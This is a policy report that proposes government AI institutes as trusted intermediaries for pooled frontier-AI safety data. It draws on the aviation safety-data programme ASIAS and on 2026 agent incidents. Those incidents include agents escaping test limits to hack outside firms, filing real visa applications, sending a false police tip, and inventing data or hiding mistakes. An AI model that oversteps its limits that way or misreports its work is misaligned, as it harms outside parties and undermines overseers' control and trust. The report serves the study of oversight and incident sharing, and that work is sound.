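# Government AI safety institutes as trusted intermediaries for pooled safety data

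## What would a trusted intermediary for AI safety data do?

A trusted intermediary is a body that receives confidential data from competitors, hides who supplied it and returns only findings from the pooled data. US airlines have used one since 2007. They send safety records to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for US government agencies. MITRE studies the records together under the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration funds. An airline can learn that other carriers have met the same hazard, but not which carriers.

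No arrangement of this kind covers all the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Two government institutes are the obvious candidates to run one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The new name follows a recent executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

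A trusted intermediary first receives data under terms that fix who may see them and for what purpose. It then de-identifies the data by removing or altering whatever would reveal which company or person a record came from. Deleting the company's name is rarely enough, because a model's version number, the date of a test or the name of a contractor can also reveal the source. Finally, it shares its analysis with everyone who contributed, covering how often a failure occurs, what the cases have in common and which precautions caught it. Most of the value lies in this analysis, which a body that only passed messages along would not provide.

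Sharing data through a trusted intermediary differs from reporting to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and serves collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event, usually because a law or order requires it. A trusted intermediary is for information sharing, though a government institute might be asked to do both.

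### The agent incidents of 2026

In a series of failures in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) reached real computer systems that their operators had meant to keep off limits. A trusted intermediary would have had data from failures like these to work with. US agencies now use "control incident" for an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected.

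The first case to become public involved Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic then searched its test records and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). OpenAI (2026) then disclosed two more episodes, separate from the Hugging Face breach. Meta announced one the next day (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed three in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported on them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

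All four developers had a case involving Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that tests models' hacking abilities for developers before release. Its test environment had a working internet connection that should not have been there. Irregular's spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The firm later told Sabin much the same about Google's case.

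Other disclosures did not involve Irregular. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which agents had, among other things, invented data and hidden mistakes (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department site. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

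| Developer and episode | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | On or before 16 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Lau and colleagues |
| Anthropic, tests with Irregular | From April | 23–24 July, in its own review | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, tests with Irregular | No date given | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | OpenAI |
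| OpenAI, tests run by AISI | 25–28 July | 3 August, from AISI | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta, tests with Irregular | No date given | From Irregular, no date given | 5 August | The Straits Times |
| Google, tests with Irregular | May | Late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September | Sabin |
| OpenAI, six further incidents | Within the six months to September | No date given | 16 September | Wheatley |
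| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | No date given | October | Hoefer |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | October | Hoefer |

### What developers could contribute

Incident reports give other developers something to search for. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's statement two days earlier. Its staff went through 141,006 test runs and found six that mattered. Nobody outside Anthropic had complained, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

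A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent in a closed test might find an open connection and leave it alone. Another developer that learned of this could close the same gap before an agent used it. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. The Frontier Model Forum also wants near misses reported through voluntary channels. It argues that most fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report, and that a legal duty to report them all would make the serious cases hard to find.

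Evaluation results are the scores and transcripts from tests of what a model can do. A developer whose next model is a few months behind a rival's could use the rival's results to prepare safeguards in time. It could also find out whether a strange result comes from its own model or from the test. For example, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular judged that the real site the agents entered had such weak defences that most frontier models could have exploited it, so the episode revealed little about any one model. Irregular could make this judgement because it had tested several companies' models, while each of its customers had seen only its own.

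An intermediary could also pool known weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A second developer can quickly try the same input on its own model and train against it. Attackers could use a leaked collection of working jailbreaks just as quickly, so an intermediary would have to guard this material more closely than anything else it held.

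### Why rivals hold back

Developers could send all of this to each other directly, but four worries stop them. The first is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another about their business. People disagree about how justified this worry is. Current and former US antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and OpenAI's policy chief has said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver. Two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious AI threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

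Liability is the more concrete fear. A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want that record. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, and lawyers at rival firms have probably concluded that putting such details in writing is a legal risk.

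Commercial secrecy matters most for evaluation results, because tests take place before release and a competitor can learn from a transcript how strong the next model is. Irregular calls for better information sharing between organisations but wants a tailored framework in place before anyone passes on model transcripts.

Reputation is the last of the four. Irregular published its own account only after its customers had commented publicly, which it said was out of respect for their disclosure processes. The Record noted that the account gave no total number of incidents, only "several" and "a handful". Irregular also had its own reputation to protect. Semafor quotes an outside security expert who counted preventing such internet access among "basic control measures", and reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

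An intermediary that withholds companies' names does the most to ease their concerns about reputation, and eases concerns about secrecy to some extent. It does less to ease their fear of lawsuits, because a litigant who obtains the original report can use it even if the published lesson doesn't name the company.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The industry already has one sharing channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement limits sharing to three categories of information, which the Forum defines as follows.

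- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws are defects that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including the people behind them and the routes they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

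Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, including better evaluations, stronger defences against known attacks and preparation for incidents. The Forum has built what it describes as legal and technical architecture to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Its brief mentions no step for removing the supplier's identity. The agreement therefore covers the first and last parts of an intermediary's job better than the middle one. The Forum also states that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", in slides with the same title as the brief that it showed at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

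Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the channel works. The Forum calls its first year promising and credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gives no numbers or examples. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found it unclear how the channel is implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not among the six firms, systematically shares incident data with its peers.

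In one known use of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about Chinese competitors that train copies of their models on the models' own answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Rivals can share this information easily because the copying is done by outsiders, all three companies lose money to it, and none of them has to admit a mistake.

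The incidents of 2026 were harder to share because a fault in a contractor's test environment does not clearly fit any of the three categories, although the agents' behaviour might count as a capability of concern. All four developers that had trouble with Irregular's tests belonged to the Forum, and the agreement was more than a year old when the first of those tests went wrong. Yet Anthropic cites OpenAI's public statement, rather than a message from the Forum, as the reason for its review. The Forum says it wants to admit more companies and explore sharing with governments.

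### What a pool could have shown earlier

A pool helps most with events too rare for one company to make sense of. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500. At Anthropic's rate, and if runs were independent, a developer with 10,000 runs would have a 65 per cent chance of having no case in its records. The true chance was probably higher, since four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single scenario. An intermediary comparing several developers' records would see the common cause by the second or third report.

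In this instance, however, Irregular already had that view because it served all four companies. It says it notified the relevant ones in late July, so a pool would have saved the affected developers a few days at most. Organisations that weren't Irregular's customers had more to gain. AISI started a hacking evaluation on 25 July, the day after Anthropic had identified its three incidents and five days before Anthropic published them. On 28 July AISI discovered that agents in its own test had gone beyond their permitted range. It eventually counted 19 such events, two of them with an OpenAI model and the rest with another developer's. A prompt notice from an intermediary might have reached AISI before Anthropic published its incidents. It is doubtful that the notice would have changed the test, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face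 had been public since 21 July.

The stronger case for a pool is that the public record is still unclear. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Readers of Irregular's August account could count three affected developers, and a newspaper revealed the fourth a month later. An analyst with all the companies' records could have established the number of cases and their causes by early August, and could have told the whole industry to check the internet connections of outsourced tests without naming any company.

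The same analyst could have compared how different models behaved once there were signs that a target was real. Anthropic reports that its newest model stopped and an older one continued, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped. Records from four developers would support a firmer conclusion, but only if the analyst knew which model each record came from. De-identification removes that detail from the version the other developers see.

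Pooling reports can shorten the time between one company's discovery of a problem and another's, but it can't speed up the first discovery. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and its staff found it in late July, so for about three months there was no report to share. Publication then took six days. At Google, roughly two months or more passed before Irregular told the company, and then some seven weeks before the public heard. Sharing could help with the first discovery only if developers handed over raw test logs and someone searched them. That search is difficult because logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag the legitimate ones as well.

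Even if a pool shares anonymous lessons with the industry, the people affected by an incident still need to hear directly from the developer responsible. The organisations whose systems the agents entered needed to know what had happened to them in particular, and so did the Philadelphia police, who complained of a delay of about two months.

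## How does MITRE pool airline safety data?

ASIAS draws on records that airlines were already collecting for their own use. The most important come from two voluntary programmes. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline downloads the data an aircraft recorded in flight and searches them for signs of trouble. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and receive some protection from punishment.

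Pooling these records reveals warning signs too rare to stand out in one airline's data, such as problems with a new aircraft type. Mwendwa (2021) notes in *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* that when the Boeing 737 MAX was new, each airline and country had only a small number of flights in which to look for anomalies.

### From the cockpit to the benchmark

A crew descending towards an airport in hilly country may get a terrain warning even though the aircraft is where the controller told them to be. The recorder stores the alert, and the captain may also file an ASAP report. At PSA Airlines, for example, a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews these reports, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). An FAA representative can therefore learn of an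 event before any record of it reaches MITRE.

According to *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the airline then removes whatever identifies the crew and the company and sends the records to MITRE. The NTSB writes that MITRE does the de-identifying. Probably both do part of it. Airlines are much less anonymous to MITRE than to each other. MITRE must keep track of which airline sent what, because each airline can log in to a portal and compare its own data with the combined figures for similar airlines.

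Next, MITRE makes the records comparable. Airlines sort crew reports into different categories and often give the location only in the narrative, so MITRE translates the reports into a common vocabulary and uses software to classify them and extract the location. It treats these reports only as indicators of possible risk, since people choose what to report. Flight data can be faulty or incomplete because sensors fail and airlines don't always download everything. One airline told the DOT Office of Inspector General that it captured only about 60 to 75 per cent of its monthly data because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE can ask airlines for better data but can't recover data they never collected.

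MITRE can then combine the records with radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures. The recorder shows that an alert sounded, the crew report gives the pilots' account, and the radar track shows where the aircraft was and what was flying nearby. According to ASIAS, participants agreed to combine data at the level of individual flights only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. Matching a record to a radar track nearly identifies the flight, so airlines had to accept more than they did with simple pooling.

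The airline gets the data back in one of two forms. The first is a benchmark, such as the industry's rate of terrain alerts at a particular airport. Airlines have had benchmarks since 2010 and can use them to see whether they are doing worse than others. But PSA told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in the ASIAS displays.

The second is a study of a specific hazard. Its findings go to a joint government and industry group, in most airline cases the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which decides whether to adopt a "safety enhancement", a voluntary measure such as a new procedure, an equipment change or extra training. MITRE supplies the analysis but cannot make anyone act on it.

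Airlines also discuss safety problems they have encountered in person at InfoShare, a closed meeting that more than 500 safety professionals attend twice a year. ASIAS analysts then search the pooled data for signs of the same problems elsewhere.

### The terrain-warning study

The first ASIAS study began with alerts like the one above. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more terrain warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious. False alarms are dangerous because crews who hear enough of them may hesitate when a real one sounds.

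A single airline could have confirmed that its crews were getting these alerts, but it would have struggled to tell whether its aircraft, its procedures or the airspace caused them. MITRE combined several data sources and identified the factors that set off alerts when aircraft were in no danger (McCollum, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*). Analysts then used the findings to locate other places in the country with frequent alerts. ASIAS completed the study in 2008, and CAST adopted the first safety enhancements based on it in 2009. In all, three enhancements aimed to reduce the number of unnecessary warnings.

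The study shows the whole process working in about two years. By ASIAS's account, CAST first adopted measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident prompting them, in 2014. McCollum doesn't give the number of alerts before and after the measures, so the study shows that they were adopted but not whether they reduced risk.

### Who pays, who governs and who sees what

The FAA pays for ASIAS, and participants join free, according to *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article by the NBAA, the trade association for business aviation. Airlines still pay to collect data, which can be expensive for small or old aircraft without suitable recorders.

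In 2007, the FAA chose MITRE to run the system. MITRE already operated a federally funded research and development center for the agency, a type of contractor that works under special conflict-of-interest rules. Even so, MITRE recalls having to show the airlines that it could protect their data and keep them anonymous while still producing useful analysis. Each participant keeps ownership of the data it submits and signs a memorandum with MITRE that sets out how MITRE may store, use and pass on that data.

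When the inspector general examined ASIAS in 2013, an executive board approved every use of the data. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour unions, so the companies and employees whose records were involved had a say in each study. Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of a wider body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is now responsible for protecting participants' trust. MITRE's role is changing too. McCollum reports that the FAA plans to modernise and move the system, with MITRE as a partner.

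Membership grew quickly, though sources disagree about how many airlines took part at the start. McCollum says four agreed to share data in 2007, ASIAS lists seven that signed memoranda, and the DOT Office of Inspector General counted 11 original members. By 2013 there were 44 member airlines, but only 24 supplied flight data, which covered about 41 per cent of large-airline operations. By the programme's fifteenth year, 46 airlines contributed, and they carried out more than 99 per cent of US airline operations.

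| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributing airline | Its own data and combined industry figures | Another airline's data | ASIAS |
| FAA staff with confidential accounts, about 70 in 2013 | Combined results without identities | Which operator a result came from | DOT Office of Inspector General, NBAA |
| FAA inspectors, as of 2013 | Public data, and whatever their own airline chooses to show them | National trends from the confidential data | DOT Office of Inspector General |
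| Accident investigators at the NTSB | Summaries of crew reports without identities | The individual ASAP reports in the pool | NTSB |

The most striking restriction is on FAA inspectors, who oversee individual airlines. The FAA pays for a system that could show them which problems are spreading through the industry, but its position in 2013 was that airlines had never supplied the confidential data for use in surveillance. A few inspectors joined particular studies under strict non-disclosure rules, and most saw none of the data. The FAA gives up most of the pool's use as an enforcement tool in exchange for the airlines' cooperation.

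### The law that protects the data

Agreements with MITRE bind only those who sign them, so they do not stop a journalist or a lawyer from requesting the FAA's files under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress addressed this in 1996, in a provision now found at 49 U.S.C. 40123. It forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily provided safety or security information if the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that receiving it helps the FAA do its safety work, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security duties. The prohibition also covers other agencies that receive the information from the FAA.

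The FAA's regulation under this statute, 14 CFR Part 193, dates from 2001. It protects a type of information or a programme only if the FAA issues an order designating it as protected, which the FAA has done for both FOQA and ASAP. Under Part 193, the FAA may still release de-identified summaries to explain why it is changing a rule. It may also disclose protected information to correct an ongoing danger or to support a criminal investigation or prosecution. In 2012 Congress added a second provision, 49 U.S.C. 44735, which exempts several kinds of voluntary safety report, and studies prepared under ASIAS, from public records requests.

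These laws restrict what the government may release, but they don't prevent a court from ordering an airline to produce its own copy of a record in a lawsuit. Keeping the raw data at MITRE also gives some practical protection, because the FAA can't release files it doesn't have.

A separate rule, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved FOQA programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ASAP offers employees similar but narrower protection, and the FAA at first managed it badly. In 2009 the inspector general found that poor guidance had "allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse of the program" (Trautvetter, 2009, *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says*). The auditors wanted the FAA to state more clearly which incidents fell outside the programme and to remind employees that it was not an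 amnesty.

The promises seem to have been kept. After ten years of ASIAS, the NBAA knew of no security breach, no enforcement case that came from the data and no airline that had left over privacy. The NBAA had reason to present the record favourably because it was encouraging its members to join, but a serious breach would have been hard to keep secret among so many airlines and unions.

### NASA's separate reporting system

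The United States had a confidential reporting system for individuals three decades before ASIAS. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

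The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. It soon became clear that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA in 1976 and still runs with FAA funding.

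Anyone involved in flying can file an ASRS report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Specialists first check it for urgent hazards and alert whoever can deal with them. They then merge reports of the same event, remove identities and add the result to a database that the public can search. NASA also publishes bulletins and studies. Making the data public limits how detailed they can be. *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, by Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues, says that ASRS data support only broad conclusions and are too general for analyzing particular systems. ASIAS instead kept more detailed data and restricted access to a limited group.

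The immunity has two parts. A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prohibits the FAA from using a report to NASA in enforcement, apart from information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still discover the same violation in another way, perhaps from radar. In that case a pilot who has filed a report can escape a fine or suspension, although the violation can still go on the record. The FAA's advisory circular on the programme, AC 00-46, sets these conditions for the waiver:

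- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA makes the last condition easy to meet by stamping the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returning it as a receipt, so NASA no longer has the name. The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report quickly, and the exclusions stop them from using it to excuse reckless flying.

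### What the auditors found

The DOT Office of Inspector General has audited ASIAS twice and both times found the system useful but slow to develop. In 2013 it reported that the FAA had promised to give inspectors national trends from crew reports by December 2010 but had since moved the date to December 2015. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS, 74 per cent thought such trends would improve their oversight. An FAA headquarters office responsible for spotting national trends also lacked direct access to the confidential data.

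Eight years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that ASIAS covered 99 per cent of airline operations but that inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA also had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis, and it did not expect ASIAS to predict risks fully until 2025.

The auditors asked the FAA to pass on combined trends without identities, which would not have revealed any single airline's record. The FAA agreed in 2013 but had still not done it by 2021. This suggests that once some information is kept secret, related information that doesn't need secrecy can end up being withheld too.

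### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that several data systems had held evidence of the danger for years.

Airline pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Radar data showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That was 1.6 per cent of commercial operations at the airport. Pilots there often keep clear of other aircraft by sight, so most of these encounters were not near misses, but in 85 of them the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

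ASIAS analysts counted the 15,214 encounters after the accident. The data had been available to ASIAS beforehand, but nobody was actively monitoring them. In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the failure to act "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal. She described the source as a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, but the final report shows that the encounters came from radar data, not voluntary reports.

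ASIAS did closely watch how often airliners' onboard systems ordered pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft was dangerously close, but this measure was misleading at this airport. The systems withhold these orders below 900 feet, where the worst conflicts with helicopters occurred. There were 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7, so a comparison would have made the airport look safer than most. The systems also give milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

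ASIAS also lacked an important participant, the Army, which had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters. The Army's own database contained no near misses for the area. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were triggering alerts in airliners, and one of them changed its procedures when it found out. The pooled data could not prompt such a change before the accident because the FAA had no established process for telling the operators involved.

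Better sharing alone might not have prevented the collision. Some of the evidence was already public, including an April 2024 report to NASA's system from a pilot who had passed over a helicopter about 300 feet below and asked for better separation on that approach. The FAA's air traffic branch had access to most of the data and missed the pattern. Controllers at the airport had understood the danger without pooled data. After a near collision in 2013, their working group proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the failure to review available data and to act on recommendations.

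Investigators also had trouble agreeing on the number of close encounters. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that early and later estimates conflicted and that close encounters had no standard definition. The NTSB (2026) has since asked the FAA to write a definition, publish a database of close encounters and notify those involved while the data are still available. The last two requests conflict with how ASIAS works, because a public database would let outsiders look for patterns themselves and timely notice requires someone to identify the aircraft.

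### How much safer did ASIAS make flying?

Almost all of the 83 per cent fall in the risk of fatal airline accidents came before ASIAS, though accounts of the programme often mention it. CAST reported the fall in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. Mwendwa dates the improvement to 1998–2008 and credits better aircraft, air traffic technology, regulation and CAST itself. CAST's success is one reason ASIAS exists. As accidents became less frequent, investigators had fewer to learn from and needed data on the problems that precede them.

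The effect of ASIAS since then is hard to measure, because fatal accidents on US airlines had become so rare that a further fall would barely show in the statistics, and other safety work continued. Adopted measures are easier to count. Of the 76 safety enhancements that CAST had identified since 2007, the DOT Office of Inspector General attributed five to confidential ASIAS data by 2013. The NBAA put the number at 22 in 2017. Nobody has shown how many accidents these measures prevented.

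Individual cases give better evidence. At Denver, ASIAS analysis of collision risk between parallel runways led directly to a new angled approach to one of them in 2022. The change took about a decade. As at Washington, aircraft kept coming too close on approach, but at Denver an FAA and industry team took up the analysis and changed the procedure.

### The conditions that made it work

Seven conditions explain most of what ASIAS achieved. The Washington collision shows what can happen when the last is missing.

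1. Contributors already collected similar records, which an analyst could translate into a common form.
2. They joined voluntarily, kept ownership of their data and helped to decide how others could use them.
3. Law protected the records from public disclosure, and the regulator largely gave up using them for punishment.
4. The operator had no commercial interest in the results and no power to penalise anyone.
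5. Enough companies contributed for the combined figures to hide each of them.
6. The government paid for the analysis, and every contributor received something useful in return.
7. Everyone who contributed to a hazard took part, someone watched the data for it, and a body with the authority to fix it acted on the findings.

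## What can the US government's AI center collect from developers?

CAISSI can collect only what developers agree to give it. Five developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and since October 2026 it has also asked for reports of control incidents and near misses. MITRE also depends on airlines' consent, but signed memoranda and two statutes specify what will happen to the airlines' records. Developers know much less about what CAISSI may do with the information they provide.

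### How the center came about

The US AI Safety Institute was founded in November 2023, shortly after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. Its first job was to develop ways to measure risk and to promote good practice with more than 200 universities, companies and other partners, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on what he considered demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

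The center's purpose changed along with its name. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and wanted CAISI to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" instead. CAISI also took on reviews of foreign AI systems and began to coordinate with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 seems to have affected little besides the name.

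CAISSI remains part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. A study of pooled incident reports would arguably count as collaborative research.

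Congress does not appear to have passed a statute for the center. The executive branch created it and has renamed it twice. When Lutnick announced CAISI, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority", according to the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST has broader authority. Congress told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to support voluntary AI standards and to write guidance on voluntary data sharing between industry, federally funded research centres and government agencies. That gives NIST a plausible basis for helping to set up a pool, but no power to demand records for it.

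This lack of power could make developers more willing to cooperate. NIST's relationship to AI companies is much like NASA's to the pilots who send it reports. The lack of a statute is more of a problem. Airlines took eight years after ASIAS began to agree to combine data on individual flights, but the center changed its purpose less than two years after it opened. A developer that hands over sensitive records today can't be sure what a future commerce secretary will want to do with them.

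### The testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

Under these agreements, the center can evaluate a model before its release, continue testing it afterwards and do research with the developer. It can also test versions with reduced safeguards. These versions matter because an ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model is able to do what was asked. By early May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

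The agreements' full terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how long the center keeps its results, which other agencies may see them or whether a developer can veto a particular use. According to CAISI's press release, the agreements support "information-sharing", prompt voluntary product improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. "Information-sharing" could mean only that developers share information with the government. No published term allows the center to pass one developer's findings to another, but none forbids it to share a general lesson without naming anyone.

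The reference to international competition shows that the government has uses for the results beyond safety. Airlines and unions had seats on the board that approved each use of ASIAS data. It is unclear whether developers have any comparable say over how test results are used.

Meta is missing from both announcements, and it is unclear whether it declined an agreement, is negotiating one or was never offered one. Meta did sign the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge on safety controls, in September 2026. NDTV Profit lists the other signatories as Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares these two arrangements with the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement.

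| Company | Testing agreement with the center | White House Accord | Forum's sharing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not among the signatories | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Signed | No |
| Meta | None announced | Signed | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced | Not among the signatories | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Signed | No |

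Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three. Unlike the industry's own channel, the center reaches xAI, but it has no announced agreement with Meta, one of the four developers whose agents got out of Irregular's tests.

### What the center can already compare

The center has tested models from several companies, so it has some of the cross-company data that an intermediary would need. Like Irregular, it can judge whether a strange result comes from one model or from the test. Its data should also be easier to combine than airline crew reports, because one team can run the same test on every model.

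Developers may benefit from these comparisons without seeing them. A tester who finds a way around one model's safeguards can try the same method on another company's model and tell that company only about its own weakness. The companies would not have to disclose anything to each other, but it is unclear how often the center does this.

Some general lessons have already reached the whole industry. According to ExecutiveGov, the incident guidance that CAISSI helped write in October 2026 draws partly on its experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. Readers can't tell which advice came from those tests, or whether a problem appeared in one company's models or in all of them.

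Evaluations also miss most of what happens inside a developer. A government evaluation would need many thousands of runs to have a good chance of detecting something as rare as Anthropic's incidents, and even then it would not reproduce the faulty test environment that made them possible. The center needs developers to report such events.

### The incident reports that agencies want

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked for those reports in their joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on computer security. The last three of the document's ten voluntary practices deal with reporting.

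It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. A testing company such as Irregular could therefore report an incident itself, although its contracts might prevent this. For this reason, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to check the notice and confidentiality clauses in their contracts with model developers.

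The definition of a control incident fits the failures of 2026 well. One of the agencies' examples is unauthorised communication with outsiders, which would cover the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Another is an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error, such as the internet connection that Irregular left open.

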